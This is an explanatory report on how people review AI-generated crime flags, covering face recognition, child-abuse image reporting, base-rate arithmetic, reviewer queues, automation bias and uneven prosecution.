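# Human review of AI-flagged crimes: workload, shortcuts and uneven prosecution

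## How does an automated flag become a prosecution?

Police forces, benefit agencies and online companies hold far more messages, footage and records than their staff can review. Many now use software to search this material for possible offences. An *automated flag* is the alert the software produces when it links a person, place, file or record to a suspected offence. For example, a face recognition program might match a bank-camera image to someone's arrest photo.

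A person usually checks an automated flag before it leads to a report, an arrest, a charge or a penalty. This check is called *human review*, and the *reviewer* may be a company moderator, an analyst, a detective, a benefits caseworker, a prosecutor or a judge. Several reviewers may check the same flag as a case moves toward court. They do not all see the same evidence, and some reviewers' mistakes do more harm than others'.

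### What the software flags

Some flags are based on what a message, image or recording contains. One common technique is hash matching, in which software reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint (a hash) and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. Another is the classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise, say, a threat of violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists both among the tools the company runs on ChatGPT conversations. Detectives have begun to use similar software on evidence they already hold. According to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026), the startup Longeye is working with 12 agencies to test a system that goes through hours of jail phone calls and marks passages such as confessions.

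Flags about a suspect's identity come mostly from face recognition software, which compares a face on camera with a database of photographs and returns the most likely matches. In these cases, it may be clear that a crime took place but not whether the software has found the right person.

When an automated flag identifies only a place, there is no suspect until an officer arrives and stops someone. Gunshot sensors, for example, send officers to a street corner, and predictive policing software sends patrols to areas where past crime data suggest more crime to come.

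Flags on records come from searching databases for suspicious patterns, such as a benefit claim that does not fit the claimant's tax file or an odd travel history. EU law requires airlines to send passenger data to the police, and *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021) puts Austria's collection alone at almost 24 million entries. According to a 404 Media investigation that Cushing relayed in Techdirt in September 2026, US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. The reviewer of such a flag starts with a pattern and has to find out whether any offence took place.

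### From the scan to the courtroom

At an online company, the first reviewer is an employee or contractor. When OpenAI's software flags a conversation, trained staff read it along with the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers must guess at intent from words and account activity, so a crime novelist mistaken for a threat may lose an account or be visited by the police.

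Reviewers can also fail to report a dangerous user, and people can die as a result. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, said in a letter to a Canadian minister that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referral at the time. O'Leary added that the company would refer the account under its revised criteria.

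Images of child sexual abuse take a longer route. US law requires platforms to report those they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. NCMEC's reporting channel, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Some of these are *false positives*, which are flags on something that is not an offence or on the wrong person. An example is a lawful picture of an adult reported as a picture of a child. Shelby Grossman, a Stanford researcher who has studied the tipline, gave one reason for false positives in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024): platforms can be fined for failing to report an illegal image they know about, so they have an incentive to report borderline material too. Such a mistake does the platform little harm, but it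 takes up an officer's working time and may put an innocent user under suspicion.

NCMEC's analysts review the report next. They assess what kind of exploitation it concerns, whether a child may be in imminent danger and where the events might be taking place, according to NCMEC's *The CyberTipline*. Most reports about users in the United States then go to a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force, which can investigate a report, hand it to local police or close it.

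The detective who opens the report may find little to work with. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. It describes reports that give names that are probably fake or lack the IP address that would help trace the uploader. The detective may also need a search warrant to view the image, because some US courts require one if the platform relied on a hash match and no employee opened the file. NCMEC's staff don't open such files either, because a court has ruled that the same constitutional limits apply to them. A report can therefore reach a detective without anyone at the platform or NCMEC having looked at the image.

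A police officer is often the first person to review a face recognition match. British police forces use the technology live, with cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, the officer first judges whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what else to do. Because the officer can question the person on the spot, a mistake may be cleared up in a few minutes, though it can go further.

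A search after the crime is riskier, because the detective has only a camera image and a list of people who resemble the offender. The offender may not be on the list. In joint best practices, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security advise police to review the top candidates by hand before choosing one. They also tell police to treat a match as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identification or for probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest.

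A lead becomes a case through *corroboration*, which is evidence of guilt that does not come from the flag itself. Phone location data that put the suspect in the shop at the time of the theft would corroborate a face match. A line-up is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software picked the suspect for resembling the offender, and a witness who then picks the same face may only be confirming the resemblance. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, argued in a letter on the state's face recognition policy that a false match often biases later identifications.

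If the detective asks for an arrest warrant, a judge reviews the request, relying largely on the detective's written account of the investigation. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case where this was a problem. Police had jailed a man for cheque fraud, allegedly on a face match alone, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing. A federal judge let the suit proceed, finding "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified the man.

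Disclosing that AI helped write a police report can change the outcome of a case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause in a drink-driving case after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. No software had flagged the driver, but the case is relevant because later reviewers rely on police reports, and officers now write some of them with the help of software.

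The harm from a mistake rises steeply once someone is arrested. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, and she alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence to corroborate it, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). A Florida father lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026).

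The prosecutor reads the police file and decides whether to charge. If the file names a suspect but omits that a program proposed the name, the prosecutor has little reason to question the match. If the accused pleads guilty, the case usually ends before anyone tests the flag in court. Contesting the charge takes time and usually a lawyer, who has to find out that software was used before asking how well it works. Some people never respond, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, and in certain procedures for minor offences and benefit debts, a court or agency can then decide without them.

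### Approving too much and skipping too much

A reviewer with too many flags can save time by approving them unread, which puts innocent people under investigation. Closing flags unread or leaving them in the queue also saves time, but real offences then go unnoticed.

Two terms describe the first failure. *Automation bias* is a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not point out. For example, a detective might see a match score of 98% and stop comparing the two faces. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), attributes this bias to a belief that the system is based on maths and data, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). *Rubber-stamping* means approving flags without independently looking at the evidence. A caseworker who signs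 200 fraud notices in an afternoon is rubber-stamping them, and may well think the software is poor. Training might correct misplaced trust, but it would not help a caseworker who has no time to check.

The legal test in Britain considers what the reviewer can do and does. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person with the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision before it takes effect. An *override* is a decision that departs from the software's output, as when an officer sees that the passer-by is twenty years too young to match an alert and lets them walk on. The ICO's evidence comes from recruitment, not crime, but the pattern is relevant. Employers told the ICO that managers reviewed every applicant's score, but it often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. Employers also could not consistently show how they guarded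 against over-reliance on the scores when applications piled up. The same manager could review one application carefully and approve the rejection of the next with little scrutiny.

Skipping is harder to judge, because some of it is necessary. *Triage* means sorting cases to decide which to handle first, later or not at all. A detective who puts a new video of abuse ahead of a decades-old image is triaging sensibly. Triage fails when a report given low priority would have led police to an abused child. Officers told Grossman and colleagues that they spend time on reports they should have set aside and overlook others that seem minor but could reveal ongoing abuse. Evidence of crimes already under investigation may also go unreviewed. Longeye's chief executive told Axios that about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect, though his company sells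 a product meant to solve that problem.

Caution at one stage also adds work at the next. A platform that reports every doubtful image protects itself against missing an offence, but it gives detectives a longer queue, and they may miss an offence as a result.

### Does overload cause the errors?

Critics of these systems often make, or assume, a causal argument with four links:

1. Flags exceed the capacity of the people who review them.
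2. Overload makes reviewers take shortcuts.
3. The shortcuts produce errors.
4. The errors fall hardest on people with little money or legal help.

The first link depends on how many flags, reviewers and minutes there are. When the base rate (the share of screened items or people that really involve an offence) is very low, even accurate software can raise more wrong flags than right ones. Police who receive CyberTipline reports plainly have more than they can investigate. London's live face recognition, by contrast, seems to add little to reviewers' workload through false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the force's commissioner as counting 12 in a year in which more than three million faces passed the cameras. That is the force's own figure, and it leaves out any wanted people the cameras failed to recognise, but 12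 false alerts a year are too few to overwhelm reviewers.

The second link requires that the reviewer cut a corner because of the workload. Adensamer and Klausner give a reason to expect this. Organisations that bring in decision software typically expect staff to decide faster while still holding them responsible for the result. Experimenters can test the idea by varying the workload, but case reports seldom record how busy anyone was. Other explanations often fit at least as well. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people reviewed the flag, and O'Leary's letter attributes the decision to the referral threshold, not to a queue. The Kentucky lawsuit concerns what a detective failed to verify and what he left out of a warrant application, and ID Tech reports nothing about his caseload. Sometimes the obstacle to review is a legal rule, as with the files that police may not open, or an employer's decision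 to save money on reviewers.

A shortcut does harm only if the skipped check would have caught an error that nobody catches later. Whether it does harm therefore depends on how independently the reviewers work. If six reviewers all rely on the first one's summary, their reviews amount to little more than one check.

The last link involves both whom the software wrongly flags and who can quickly clear themselves. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of ten false alerts in London involved Black people, an imbalance that the police called statistically insignificant in so small a sample. The man in Kentucky could show that he had been elsewhere, but someone who had spent that day alone might not have been able to. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to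 the technology in recent years. That count covers only arrests that came to light, often because the person found a lawyer or a reporter, so it probably omits people who pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

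## Why can an accurate detector still overwhelm its reviewers?

When nearly everything a detector scans is innocent, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than reviewers have time to check. Suppose a company scans ten million messages a month and 1 in 10,000 is criminal (the base rate), for a total of 1,000 criminal messages. The detector catches 95% of them, or 950. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,000, which adds 49,995 false positives. Reviewers therefore receive 50,945 flags, fewer than 2% of which are correct.

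This detector classifies 99.5% of all messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99% and find no real cases. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) therefore proposes judging a detector by how many real cases it finds when it can flag only as many messages as people can review.

The company has ten reviewers, who each spend 120 hours a month on flags. That gives them about 85 seconds per flag. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 7,200 flags a month, or 14% of the total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. Here V × L is about 8,490 hours and C is 1,200, so the company would need 71 reviewers to check every flag.

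If the ten reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag and pick flags at random, they will open about 134 of the 950 real cases and leave 816 unread. If they instead review every flag, at 85 seconds each, they might pass on 2% of the false flags and 90% of the true ones. About 1,000 innocent messages and 855 criminal ones would then go forward. Rejecting 98% of the false flags at that speed is a respectable result, but more than half of the messages that go forward would still be innocent.

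Those last two percentages are guesses, but researchers who model real systems have to guess too. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment network, assumes that analysts wrongly block 3% of the legitimate payments they review and correctly block 50% to 85% of the fraudulent ones, depending on the type of fraud. It also assumes a median review time of six minutes, for which it reports finding no public source.

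### What precision depends on

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate, the detection rate (the share of real cases that the detector catches) and the false positive rate (the share of innocent items that it flags):

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The table changes one number in the example at a time.

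| Change | Correct flags | False positives | Precision | Review time available per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% | 85 seconds |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 1,000 | 49,995 | 2.0% | 85 seconds |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% | 30 seconds |
| False positive rate falls to 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% | 12 minutes |
| False positive rate falls to 0.005% | 950 | 500 | 66% | 50 minutes |

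Catching every criminal message barely changes precision, the share of flags that are correct. A higher base rate makes each flag much more likely to be correct, but it also gives reviewers more real cases to read, and so less time per flag. High precision therefore doesn't guarantee a manageable workload, and only a lower false positive rate improves both.

The false-positive rate needed to keep reviewers from being overwhelmed can be extremely low. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by attackers. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, software that caught every attack could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve this. Some systems now have reported rates that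 low. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts in more than three million faces, or about 4 per million, which would add only about 4 false positives a day to Axelsson's example. But comparing faces with a watchlist is a different task from deciding whether a message is a threat or a joke.

The detector in the example is 190 times as likely to flag a criminal message as an innocent one (95% against 0.5%). But there are 9,999 innocent messages for every criminal one, so it still raises about 53 wrong flags for each right one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls it the prosecutor's fallacy to infer from a low false positive rate that a flagged user is almost certainly guilty. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that EU judges and legislators also struggle to account for base rates when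 they deal with mass surveillance.

The size of a search matters for the same reason, because the expected number of false matches is the number of innocent people searched times the false positive rate. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, that number is far below one in forensic DNA searches, so a match keeps most of its weight as evidence. In mass surveillance it is far above one, so some innocent people will match by chance. An agency can improve its precision by searching only accounts or people it already has reason to suspect, because the base rate among them is higher.

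### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more crimes but also flags more innocent people.

When reviewers are short of time, a higher threshold can help them find more crimes. Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the detector catches only 70% of criminal messages but wrongly flags only 0.05% of innocent ones. The number of flags falls to about 5,700, which gives reviewers more than 12 minutes for each. They can now read all 700 real cases, compared with 134 when they spent ten minutes on each flag in the longer queue. However, the detector now misses 300 criminal messages, up from 50.

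That trade-off is invented, but a real one can be much worse. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared simple rules with a trained model, assuming that an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert. The rules produced about ten times as many alerts as investigators could handle. At a setting where a small team could review the model's alerts, the model caught only about 3.8% of the laundering. An agency could report that its queue was under control while missing nearly all the laundering.

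An operator can also require several matches before anyone reviews them. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on customers' devices, which would have alerted the company only after at least thirty matches on one device. Thirty false matches on one device are extremely unlikely if they occur independently, but they may not, since someone with many similar lawful photos could trigger a series of them. *Bugs in our Pockets* also warned that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold.

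### Waiting times near full capacity

Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough hours on paper, because flags do not arrive evenly. The *load* is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming flags would take up. A basic result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time before a reviewer opens a flag:

mean wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

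At 80% load, a flag waits 4 times as long as a review takes, which is 40 minutes if each review takes ten. At 95% load, it waits 19 times as long, or more than three hours. The wait grows without limit as the load approaches 100%, and above that the backlog keeps growing.

The formula describes a single reviewer who takes flags in order of arrival. It assumes flags arrive at random at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short and a few run very long. It also assumes no flag expires and the reviewer never speeds up or skips one. Ten reviewers sharing a queue have shorter waits at the same load, because whoever finishes first takes the next flag, but their backlog also grows steadily when the load exceeds 100%. Waits are longer when flags arrive in bursts.

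The company in the example is at 708% load. If its reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag, the backlog grows by 43,745 flags a month and passes half a million within a year. In practice, the company would have to drop flags or its reviewers would have to speed up.

A sensible manager leaves some slack, but losing staff can use it up. *PixSim*'s standard team of six analysts has a load of 80%, so losing half of them would push it to 160%. Averages can also hide shortages. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a method that decides which transactions software may handle alone and which need human review. On one set of card payments, an average of 46% needed review, yet a team able to review half of all payments would have been short of capacity in 41% of the periods tested. The calculation counted reviews but did not model how long they took.

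### Why the flags keep coming

Scanning costs little compared with review. If the company in the example scans another million messages, the extra computing may cost it little, but the scan will produce about 5,100 more flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would keep seven more reviewers busy. The people who decide how much to scan may not pay for the review, which the police often do.

Some designers deliberately accept extra false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for hackers who misuse a computer's own tools. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, but the paper still considers it better to have analysts sift through false alarms than to risk missing an attack. That is reasonable if the analysts have time.

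The law can also encourage platforms to send borderline images to the CyberTipline. Under the U.S. Code, a platform with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. Section 2258B protects platforms from most lawsuits and criminal charges over the reports they do make. Platforms have no duty to scan, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* points out, so a platform that doesn't scan will not be fined for the images it misses.

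Banks have a similar reason to over-report suspected money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled a bank that is fined for not reporting a transaction that the government later prosecutes, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is too high, the bank starts reporting transactions that it hardly suspects. In the extreme case it reports every transaction, and investigators learn nothing from its reports. Takáts noted that US fines and reports had both risen while money laundering prosecutions had fallen, which fits the model, though prosecutions can fall for other reasons. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

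Evidence from Italy complicates this account. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones. Pressure can therefore lead banks to report real suspicions as well as to pad their filings. Investigators have more to read in both cases. *Know your red flags* (Meinzer, 2025) describes financial intelligence units facing a growing volume of reports after record fines led to a sharp rise in filings.

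Thirty new lawsuits and seven earlier ones blame OpenAI for not telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The company has told Canadian ministers that a user no longer needs to mention a target, means and timing to be referred, and it has promised to review its detection thresholds periodically (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

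The effect on innocent users is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. In one case, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about his conversations to the FBI. He was accused of planning to kill his son, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

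### Can better software clear the queue?

In the example, cutting the false positive rate tenfold while keeping the same detection rate leaves about 5,950 flags and reduces the reviewers' load to 83% of capacity. Five out of six flags would still be wrong, but the reviewers would have time to identify them.

Removing duplicates helps too. OpenAI acknowledged in its child safety report for the first half of 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or content. If half the flags in the example were repeats, removing them would double the time per flag to 170 seconds, still far short of ten minutes. To reach ten minutes, duplicates would have to make up 86% of the queue. That share is more plausible for a widely shared image than for threats that people write themselves. When two people upload the same image, a reviewer may need to judge it only once, but the police still have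 two suspects to investigate.

A combination is more realistic. If half the flags are duplicates and the false positive rate falls to a fifth of its original level, about 5,500 flags remain and the load is 76%.

These gains last only if the company does not use them to scan more. Even with the tenfold better detector, a 21% rise in messages would use up all the reviewers' time. In network security, false positive percentages fell only about tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data grew by considerably more, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022).

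## Does a heavy workload make people defer to software or skip checks?

People defer to software even when they are not especially busy. Extra work can make them defer more, but few experiments have varied the workload, and their results conflict. A reviewer may approve or dismiss a flag without checking it for at least four reasons:

- The reviewer has too little time.
- The reviewer's attention lapses.
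- The software is usually right, so the reviewer has learned to trust it.
- The reviewer fears blame for overruling the software and turning out to be wrong.

These problems need different remedies. Hiring more people gives each reviewer more time but does little to correct misplaced trust in the software. If an agency punishes mistaken overrides, even a reviewer with a light workload has a reason to go along with the software.

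### Deferring without extra work

One of the best-known experiments on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simple flight simulator. It compared students who had a computer aid with students who had only the instruments. The aid announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told its users that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always accurate.

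Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some of the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to alert its users to six of the events, and they missed 41% of these, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and its users followed 65% of these wrong instructions.

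Even so, the students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly, about 89 compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was right most of the time. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the aid had worked, and might not notice the new errors that came with it.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges. People can evidently rely on a tool even when they doubt it, so telling reviewers that their software makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

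The experiment did not vary the workload, and both groups rated the task as equally difficult, so it shows that an aid can make people less watchful without any increase in work. But the students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout, and some may have relied on the aid because they were busy doing that.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system gave airline pilots a false engine-fire alert. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. A detective may likewise know that a face match is only a lead and still treat it as an identification.

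*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a newer randomised trial in which physicians who used a large language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. The size of the effect varies a good deal between studies. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. They pooled the few studies that allowed a comparison and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. They also found that decision software usually improved performance overall, as it did in the flight simulator.

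### What happens when people have more to do

The clearest evidence that workload matters comes from experiments that give people more than one task. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. In one experiment they reviewed, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges. When the program was consistently reliable, participants caught only about a third of its failures, compared with nearly all of them when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

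The same experiment shows the effect of learned trust. Another group did the same three tasks with a program that alternated between high and low reliability, and they caught about four-fifths of its failures. The workload was the same, so the difference must come from what the participants had learned to expect. Lapsing attention and learned trust seem to reinforce each other, because busy people look away from whatever has given them the least trouble.

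Workload also affects whether people choose to use automation at all. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 35% of students used an automated option under normal conditions and 50% did so under a high workload. The share using it did not fall when the automation later failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. The increase among students is substantial, but half of them still preferred to do the work themselves when busy.

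Time limits have a more direct effect. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed people an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then asked for their own. Some participants had about ten seconds per case and others up to 25. When the AI was wrong, those with more time were more likely to disagree with it, because correcting a first impression takes time and ten seconds was often too short.

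Patent offices provide evidence from real work. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. According to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. Examiners review applications from people rather than flags from software, but the tasks are closely similar. An examiner must find evidence to reject an application, while granting one takes much less work. When time is short, reviewers are likely to drift towards whichever answer is easier to justify.

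The easiest option for a busy reviewer may be to approve a flag or to dismiss it. A moderator who can close a report with one click but must write a page to refer it to the police will probably close too many. A caseworker whose system issues a penalty notice unless someone intervenes will probably let too many notices go out. An agency that cannot hire more reviewers can therefore still change the direction of the errors by changing which option requires the paperwork.

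Not all the evidence points to overload. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with the help of software that sometimes failed to warn of a dangerous prescription. Students who missed the dangerous prescriptions reported a lighter mental load than those who caught them, apparently because they had put less thought into the task. The researchers had expected more errors under a heavier load. Self-reports cannot show whether the lighter load led students to rely on the software or resulted from relying on it.

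*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined people who had to take a task back from software. Participants who reported a higher workload were less accurate after taking over from the more heavily automated version. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues found no such link. Neither result fully fits the popular theory that automation makes people careless by leaving them too little to do.

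Goddard and colleagues list workload, complex tasks and time limits among the conditions that seem to make automation bias worse, which is a fair reading of the research as a whole. The experiments with a second task show large effects on attention, and the ones with short time limits show that people need time to reject bad advice. But an agency couldn't use either kind to predict how many more errors its reviewers would make if their queue doubled.

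### Rare offences are easier to miss

A reviewer who looks at every item can still overlook an offence because offences are so uncommon. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which participants looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

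People miss rare targets largely because, after dozens of empty images, they give up sooner on each one, often before they would normally have found anything. Some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets with that option when the searches were harder and closer to real baggage screening.

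Reviewers are affected by how rare offences are in their queue, not by how rare they are among everything the software scanned. At the message-scanning company in the earlier example, almost 2% of the flags are correct, which is close to the condition in which Wolfe's participants missed the most. The higher threshold would raise that share to about 12%, which could make reviewers more alert as well as less rushed. However, reading a message is too different from searching an X-ray to assume that Wolfe's percentages apply.

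The low-prevalence effect does not require a heavy workload. Wolfe's participants could take as long as they liked over each image. Even if an agency hired enough reviewers to read every flag properly, they might still miss real offences, because most of what they read would be innocent.

Reviewers who see mostly false flags may also learn to distrust the software. The aid in the flight simulator was right 94% of the time, so following it was usually correct. If a detector is right only 2% of the time, a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible would do better to dismiss every flag. Hospitals already have this problem. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient.

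Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and tried to separate the effect of the number of alerts from the effect of workload. For each additional reminder the software showed during an appointment, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders they had seen before. But the researchers found no evidence that workload itself, measured by things like the number of patients, made a difference. The clinicians seem to have ignored reminders more because they had learned to distrust a repetitive source than because they were exhausted.

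We can guess which way a reviewer will err from how accurate the software is. Reviewers tend to approve flags without checking them if the software is nearly always right, and to dismiss them without checking if it is nearly always wrong. A detective who receives one face match a month, from a system that has worked before, is at risk of approving it too readily. A moderator with several hundred dubious flags a day is at risk of dismissing them all. The moderator is much busier, but the difference in accuracy would push them toward different errors even if their workloads were equal.

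### Following advice selectively

How often people follow software matters, but so does whose cases they follow it in. Selective adherence means following software when it agrees with what one already believes and overruling it otherwise. For example, a benefits caseworker might accept fraud flags on immigrants but double-check flags on everyone else, and the caseworker's overall approval rate might still look ordinary.

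Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for deference to software in the Netherlands, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants read a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and then made a staffing decision. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people might still defer too much to both.

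A second experiment with 904 people produced the same result. Participants were also more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern called selective adherence. They did this with the expert's advice as well as the algorithm's.

The third experiment is the most relevant to official decisions because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Civil servants may just behave differently from the public, or take more care when they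 know researchers are watching.

An experiment on pretrial release, the decision whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial, also provides evidence of unequal use of software. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited several hundred people online and asked them to predict whether real defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some saw a computer-generated risk score, which improved their predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it. They were also poor at judging the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions.

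Scores that pointed to a higher risk influenced participants more when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Participants therefore introduced a bias during review that testing the software alone would not have revealed. However, they were not judges and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Judges have training and a public reputation, and many of them often overrule risk scores.

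Neither team varied how busy participants were, so these experiments do not test whether tired caseworkers rely more on stereotypes. They might, since stereotypes are quick to apply. If selective adherence occurs at an ordinary workload, shortening the queue of cases will not eliminate it.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble is safer approving a flag than dismissing it. If a fraud analyst clears a flagged claimant who later turns out to be a fraudster, the record will show that the analyst dismissed the software's warning. If the analyst instead approves a flag on an innocent claimant, the mistake may never come to light, and the analyst can blame the software if it does.

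Holding people responsible for their results can make them check software more carefully. *Check the box!*, a paper on software for choosing job applicants, summarises flight-simulator research in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What reviewers must account for matters, because they have a reason to check approvals if they answer for every wrong decision, but a reason to avoid overriding the software if they answer only for overrides.

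In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the same kind of simulator, and *Check the box!* reports that pairs were just as prone to automation bias as students working alone. Each member of a pair may assume the other is watching. The same could happen when a supervisor signs off on an analyst's decision, or when a prosecutor assumes a detective has tested the match.

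Warnings about automation bias worked better in that experiment. Students did better than the control group when the experimenters taught them about the bias and urged them to verify the aid's advice. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the errors without eliminating them.

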